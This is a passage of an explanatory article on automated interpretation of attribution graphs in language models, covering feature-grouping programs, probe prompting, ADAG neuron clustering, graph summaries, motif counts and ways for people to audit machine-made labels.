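The program leads on the first test partly because of how the test is designed. The program groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test also compares descriptions, whereas people may group two features because they feed the same node. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features. A person who groups 34 of several hundred features probably leaves out many related ones, which makes the right option harder to pick out. On the second test, which uses texts, the program and the human annotators did about equally well.

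A better test is whether the program finds a step that researchers already know about. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and the program produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three graphs, and the pruned graph for the third didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

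The same program failed on addition. Across about 200 addition prompts, it produced 1,885 groups, of which only 12 had names that described a mechanism. About 65% were named after symbols in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29% represented outputting a number. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second. Gemma-2 2B may not use the known steps of addition, which researchers worked out mostly in other models, but groups for digits and plus signs would not explain any method of adding.

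The likely cause is that the descriptions are based on ordinary texts, where numbers are mostly dates, prices and quantities, so a feature that helps with a sum gets a description like "year digits". The program also ignores each feature's layer, its token position and all the edges, information that a human tracer uses constantly.

### Grouping features by what they do

Probe prompting replaces the general example texts with a few sentences written for the graph at hand. As *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* described it in November 2025, the method has three main stages:

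1. The software generates the graph and keeps the most influential features.
2. A language model lists the concepts in the prompt and writes a short probe sentence for each, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software then measures every feature on every probe.
3. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode.

A feature in layer 20 shows why the probes help. On the Dallas prompt it peaks on "is", which reveals little about its role. Across the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so under the naming rules it becomes "Say (capital)". A feature can get a "Say" name only if it peaks mainly on such function words and is in layer 7 or later. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes is named after that word, and one whose activity spreads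 over the whole sentence is classified as a relationship.

Probe prompting takes every name from the prompt or the probes. This is convenient, but it means that even an irrelevant feature will get a name that seems to belong in the explanation. Neuronpedia labeled one early feature in the Dallas graph "AssemblyCulture", and probe prompting renamed it "(texas) related". The post supports the new name with the feature's top example text, a Texas government document, which is weak evidence. The results also depend on the choice of probes. With English probes on a French prompt, the method found no valid groups until the developer replaced or supplemented the English probes and function words with French ones.

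The first scores didn't test the grouping because, according to the post, they depend on which features are in the subgraph and hardly at all on how the software groups them. On five prompts, the subgraphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54, against 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graphs. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo report 0.83 and 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human diagram. Their version places 458 features in eight groups, over twenty times as many features as the human annotators grouped, so its higher scores are unsurprising.

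The revised method of June 2026 adds a fourth stage that tests the groups. For example, to change the model's answer from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, the software suppresses the groups for Indiana and amplifies those from a Minnesota graph, then checks whether the model names the new capital. One control steers the same number of random features from the same layers. Another steers the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the groups. The table gives the share of successful swaps.

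| Task | Pairs | Named groups | Most influential features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The gap between the named groups and the controls is good evidence that the names are meaningful, but the success rates come from a lenient test. For each pair, the software tried seven combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked, and one success was enough. Some combinations also include features that directly promote the new answer, so a success may not be evidence about the intermediate step.

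Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with the human ones, using Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups succeeded on 40 states and the human groups on 38, effectively a tie. The comparison covers only one human diagram, and only half of each swap because the source groups always came from the software. In three of the four tasks, random features weakened the original answer more than the named groups did. This is another reason, when steering by hand, to prefer tests that predict a particular new answer, such as the California one.

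*ADAG*, which researchers at Stanford University and the research lab Transluce published in April 2026, measures what each node does on the prompts under study. Its nodes are MLP neurons, and each gets an attribution profile with two parts:

input_i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output_j = m · ∂y_j/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the vector of input token i, and y_j is the logit of candidate answer j. The first part gives each token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the second gives the neuron's contribution to each candidate answer. Ordinary example texts mark only the token where a neuron fires. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so in later layers the tokens that caused it are often further back.

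To group neurons, the software compares both parts of their profiles. If a is the cosine similarity of two neurons' inputs and c that of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is

S = 2ac / (a + c)

averaged over the prompts on which both appear. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and c = 0.1 get 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore end up apart, which avoids the cancelling effects that can make a hand-made supernode misleading. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The user still has to choose the number of groups.

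Two language models then label each group. The first, the explainer, writes a description. The second, the simulator, predicts the group's profile from that description alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight groups that people had already picked out in the Dallas circuit, the explainer's descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and an expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the explainer scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. But the explainer got 20 attempts at each description, and only the attempt that scored highest with the simulator counted. Part of its lead on outputs may come from having more attempts and from writing in a way that suits the simulator.

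The full pipeline sorted the neurons for all the state-capital prompts into 64 groups and recovered the main steps of the Dallas circuit without human labels. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", and switching off "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Of the 25 groups with published results for this prompt, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. The researchers also used the method to find groups that affect how often the model gives harmful medical advice.

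The labels are less stable than these results suggest. Group C0 is labeled "western state capitals" in the steering results but "Montana capitals" in the list of descriptions, where the description of its inputs mentions state names containing "ill". A reader who saw only one label would have no reason to doubt it.

### Summaries of whole graphs

Even a well-grouped graph takes time to read, but a language model can reduce it further. Franco and his co-authors gave Claude the traced graph with its edge labels for the diagrams in their 2026 study of prompt-specific circuits, and Claude helped reduce the graph to its most important paths. They kept the full graph for auditing in an interactive viewer, where readers can hide weak edges and remove nodes that don't connect to the output. Clicking an edge shows its weight, its label and the 40 texts behind the label.

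These texts matter because a label can leave out what kind of examples it was based on. In one diagram, GPT-2 small has to complete "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The key edges are labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and nearly all the published examples behind that label are code and formulas, such as "col2" after "col1". The label seems to explain how the model finds Kelly, and it may well be right, since Kelly is also the second of two. But it generalises from variable names to people, which readers can't tell from the summary alone.

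Franco reports no test of how accurately Claude's summaries represent the graphs. The edge labels in the diagrams came from Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model than the one used for the large-scale scores, and the researchers did not run the full scoring procedure on these labels. Franco calls the machine-written labels suggestive, not conclusive. A summary based on them is subject to the same uncertainty, though it usually reads as more certain than the labels do.

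Network-motif analysis summarises a graph without using labels. A motif is a small pattern of connections, and there are 16 possible patterns among three nodes. In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, Kenney counted these patterns in 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and compared each count with those in 1,000 random graphs that had the same number of edges at each node and the same order of layers. Feed-forward loops, in which A affects C both directly and through B, were more common in every Neuronpedia graph than in its random counterparts, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against writing that relies on language models, so these figures deserve some caution.

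The pattern is plausible but not very informative. The post also reports that the graphs contain no cycles, but attribution graphs can't contain them. The random graphs apparently don't preserve token positions, and features on the same token may form more triangles because they share a residual stream. The profiles also separate tasks poorly. On a scale where 1 means the same shape, profiles for different kinds of task had similarities between 0.90 and 0.998. Pruning a single graph at different thresholds gave similarities between 0.84 and 0.99, so changing the threshold can change a profile more than changing the task does. Motif counts might still help flag unusual graphs for someone to read, which Kenney suggests but hasn't tested systematically.

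Patel and colleagues tried such a search with machine-written groups. They annotated 1,000 graphs of unfinished Wikipedia sentences for roughly $50, a task that would have taken human annotators at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated each graph for signs of interesting computation. The researchers read ten of the graphs and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2 2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups for rivers are active although the prompt never mentions water, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have planned to mention the river. It is unknown how many good graphs the rating missed among the other 990.

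All of these programs follow fixed steps or condense a finished graph. An AI agent could instead work more as a person does, opening a node and using what it finds to decide where to look next. Birardi and Paulo suggest giving an agent a limited number of actions and letting each result determine the next probe. Kenney proposes motif counts as one tool the agent could use. Neither reports a trial, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with human tracing. The most similar agent with measured results, built by Liu and colleagues, described single features and didn't have to choose a path through a graph.

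### What a person can still check

Automation increases the number of features that get a label and a group much more than the number a person can verify. In the full annotations by Patel and colleagues, an average graph had about 207 grouped features. At two minutes per dashboard, checking them all would take about seven hours, several times longer than annotating a smaller diagram by hand.

A person can instead check a random sample of 30 features in an hour. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chance rises to 21% if one in twenty is wrong, and to 74% if one in a hundred is wrong. A sample with no mistakes is therefore strong evidence against frequent mistakes, but an explanation may still depend on a single wrong label. It makes sense to judge the program by the random sample, and then to read every influential feature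 in the groups that the explanation mentions.

Neither check would have exposed the failure on addition. A feature called "plus sign" may fire on plus signs, and a person who opens its dashboard will agree with the label, but the groups don't account for the sum. To notice this, the reader has to ask what the model must have computed and look for a group that does it. When nobody knows what to expect, running the program first on a task with a known circuit shows what kinds of steps it can find, though success on state capitals is little evidence that it will work on arithmetic.

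Readers can find omissions more easily by checking the features the program left out. In the two capital-city graphs where the program overlooked the intermediate step, people found the missing features by searching the graph for a particular state or country. A list of the most influential ungrouped features would make this search quicker. Running the program again with another language model also costs little, and disagreements, such as the two labels for ADAG's group C0, show readers where to look first. Agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right, because both models would be reading the same texts.

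Steering, with random features as a control, is still the strongest check. Software can run thousands of these tests, as Birardi and Paulo did, and leave a person to examine the failures. A person also has to decide which results would support a label, because a program that counts every changed answer as a success will confirm almost any label.

Errors become harder to trace as summaries combine more graphs. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, uses the annotation method of Patel and colleagues. The study merges the graphs for single tokens into one graph per response, then matches concepts across responses to get one graph per model. The paper describes the results as showing which concepts recur, not what causes the response. Seven of the 20 responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had no transcoders, so the researchers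 traced them through Qwen3-1.7B instead. The paper discloses this substitution, but a diagram of merged concepts would not show it.

For this kind of work, the viewer becomes mainly a tool for auditing. It already has most of what an auditor needs, because machine-made groups can go into the same graph files as human ones and open in Neuronpedia. It is important that the auditor can get quickly from a claim in the summary to the features and texts behind it. Probe prompting is easier to audit because its rules are fixed. A reader can find and change the exact threshold that put a feature in a group, whereas when a language model does the grouping, the reader can only judge the result.

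### Whether detailed graphs deserve the effort

Even if the graphs become easier to read, they may not be worth producing. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team argued that researchers should start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a task with a clear result. Without such a task, they thought, it is too easy to mistake an appealing explanation for real understanding. The shift was partly a response to their own finding earlier that year that simple classifiers trained on a model's activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features.

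The studies of automated reading only partly meet this standard. Birardi and Paulo's swaps have a clear result, and the named groups beat both controls, but the controls are other ways of choosing features from the same graph. Justifying the graph itself would require its groups to beat a method that doesn't need a graph, on a problem that someone wants solved. The case for detailed graphs is that they can help explain how a model does something, which a classifier can detect without explaining. If the question is whether the model reached "Austin" through Texas or from a memorised link with Dallas, a graph at least provides possible steps that an experiment can test.

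Another objection is to the transcoders rather than the level of detail. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for studying a model's native neurons, using AI agents to do it at scale. ADAG shows some advantages of working with neurons. They are part of the original model, so there is no replacement model to train and no transcoder error to hide part of the computation. ADAG traced 10,000 addition prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, and it also ran on a model with 32 billion parameters. Earlier work by the same group found that neuron circuits can be about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

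Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and this remains a difficulty when the reading is automated. Patel and colleagues also ran their program on neuron graphs for their 100 capital-city prompts. It could assign only 21.6% of the neurons to a group, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a prompt about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont. The comparison may be unfair to neurons, because the researchers traced them with ADAG's code but grouped them by descriptions of example texts, where a neuron's many meanings all appear together. ADAG's own profiles record only what a neuron does on the prompts being studied, where it may have just one of those meanings.
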